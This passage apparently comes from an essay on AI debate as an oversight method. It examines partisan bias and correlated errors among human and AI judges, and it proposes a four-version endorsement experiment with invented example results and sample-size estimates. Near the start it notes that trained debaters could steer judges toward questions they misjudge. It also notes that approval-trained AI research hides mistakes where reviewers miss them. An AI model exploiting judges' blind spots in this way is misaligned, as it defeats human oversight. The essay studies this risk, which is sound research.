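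It is hard to decide which questions the 5% refers to. Judges might be wrong on 5% of ordinary questions but on most of the questions that trained debaters steer them towards. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that in AI-written research, training for human approval leaves mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Party loyalty is easier to deal with in one respect, because developers know to look for it wherever the judge's party has taken a position.

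Members of AI juries also share errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took repeated votes from the same small model on difficult comparisons. One vote was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5% and a majority of five 48.2%, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Juries drawn from different model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

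A panel with mixed party loyalties should help more, because opposite biases partly cancel, and Alice can't target Harbour voters if Orchard voters read the same debate. But if one member always votes with Harbour and another always votes with Orchard, the third decides every close case alone, and the developer gains nothing by paying for the other two. Mixing parties also can't cancel biases that both sides share, such as a preference for long speeches.

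Research on groups of people is mostly favourable. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors produced better articles than one-sided or moderate teams. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* found that people can become more accurate by exchanging information despite partisan bias. Allen and colleagues note that this holds even for single-party groups, though balanced groups do better. But these groups worked on articles and factual questions, whereas Harbour and Orchard jurors may disagree about the water bill because they want different things. In that case, a majority vote decides whose values prevail.

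Jurors who talk to each other should probably not know each other's party. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people believed those who shared their politics were better at tasks unrelated to politics, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. A Harbour juror might therefore listen to another Harbour voter about the forecasts instead of an Orchard voter who understands them.

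### A test with four versions of one debate

None of this research varied a true party endorsement in a debate and also estimated what informed judges would decide, but an experiment could do both.

1. The experimenter chooses bills that few people have heard of and that some elected members of both parties support. Either party's support can then be cited truthfully, and few judges will already know about it.
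2. Harbour voters state their values, for example how much they care about low bills and a full reservoir.
3. Some of them spend a day with the bill, the forecasts and experts chosen by both sides, without learning any party's position. Their verdicts are the benchmark.
4. Each of the others reads one debate in one of four versions, chosen at random. It contains no endorsement, the support of Harbour members, the support of Orchard members, or the full record of who backed the bill and who refused.
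5. Each judge gives a verdict and a probability.

The versions should otherwise be identical, with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the missing endorsement. The experimenter then needs two measurements. Let *s*₀ be the percentage of judges who support the bill without an endorsement, *s*₁ the percentage who support it with one, and *b* the percentage among informed judges. The endorsement moves verdicts by *s*₁ − *s*₀ and brings them closer to the benchmark by

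|*s*₀ − *b*| − |*s*₁ − *b*|.

A negative result means that the endorsement has moved them further away.

The next table shows invented results for good and poor bills. Informed Harbour voters support the good bills 80% of the time and the poor ones 20% of the time. Each cell gives support for good bills, then for poor ones.

| Version | Judges treat the endorsement as evidence | Judges add loyalty to the arguments | The endorsement displaces the arguments |
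|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Harbour members support it | 75 / 55 | 75 / 55 | 76 / 72 |
| Orchard members support it | 50 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 33 / 30 |
| Full record | 76 / 24 | 86 / 38 | 74 / 66 |

The gap between good and poor bills shows whether the arguments still matter. When an endorsement appears, the gap stays at 20 points in the first two columns but shrinks to 3 or 4 points under displacement. Only the full record distinguishes judges who used Harbour's support as evidence from judges who are loyal to the party. Once they know who refused, the first group ends close to the benchmark, while the loyal judges remain too favourable to both kinds of bill.

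A large shift in support doesn't show that an endorsement helped. Suppose two-thirds of the bills that Harbour members support are good. Their endorsement then brings judges in the first column from an average of 20 points away from the benchmark to 15. In the last column, it moves support by 21 points on average but leaves judges no closer to the benchmark. The proportion of good bills in the experiment has to match the party's real record, because with equal numbers of good and poor bills, even the judges in the first column would show no benefit.

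The Orchard version is most informative with a factual question, such as whether the bill will keep the reservoir from running dry. Judges who think both parties forecast equally well should respond the same way to either party's endorsement, so a difference would suggest party loyalty.

### How many judges the test needs

A shift of 9 percentage points is a sensible target, since manipulative style moved verdicts by about that much in the detective debates. Suppose 50% of judges support a bill without an endorsement and 59% with one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

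(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.09² ≈ 480 judges.

The four versions together need about 1,920 Harbour voters, and as many Orchard voters if the experimenter wants separate results for them.

Displacement takes more judges to detect because it is a change in the gap between two percentages. Detecting a 9-point change in the gap between good and poor bills takes about 950 judges for each kind of bill in each version, or about 3,800 to compare just two versions. Detecting a complete collapse of the gap, like the one in the table, would take far fewer.

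The effect of an endorsement probably varies between debates, which these numbers don't account for. Using 40 debates with 12 judges per version would therefore give a better estimate of the general effect than using one debate with 480 judges per version.

### The weak point of the benchmark

A benchmark with many debates requires many informed judges, because each bill needs its own group. If 50 informed judges split 60 to 40 in favour, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, larger than the shift the test is meant to detect. With 200 judges, it is about 7 points. Keeping only bills on which informed judges nearly agree would reduce the error, but it would leave out the difficult bills on which Mara is most likely to need help.

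Even professionals with time to investigate disagree. Allen and colleagues let three fact-checkers spend up to 30 minutes researching each article, and all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of them. Their accuracy ratings correlated at an average of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones. The fact-checkers were judging whether statements were true, whereas informed judges of a bill also have to weigh competing values.

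Informed judges could also share a mistake. If Harbour voters all trust the same flawed forecast, a day with the documents won't help, and the experiment would count an endorsement as helpful even though it led others to the same mistake. The experimenter can check for this by giving informed Orchard voters the same documents and asking both groups how much water the bill would save. If their answers differ widely, at least one group has the facts wrong, and that bill should not count towards the result.
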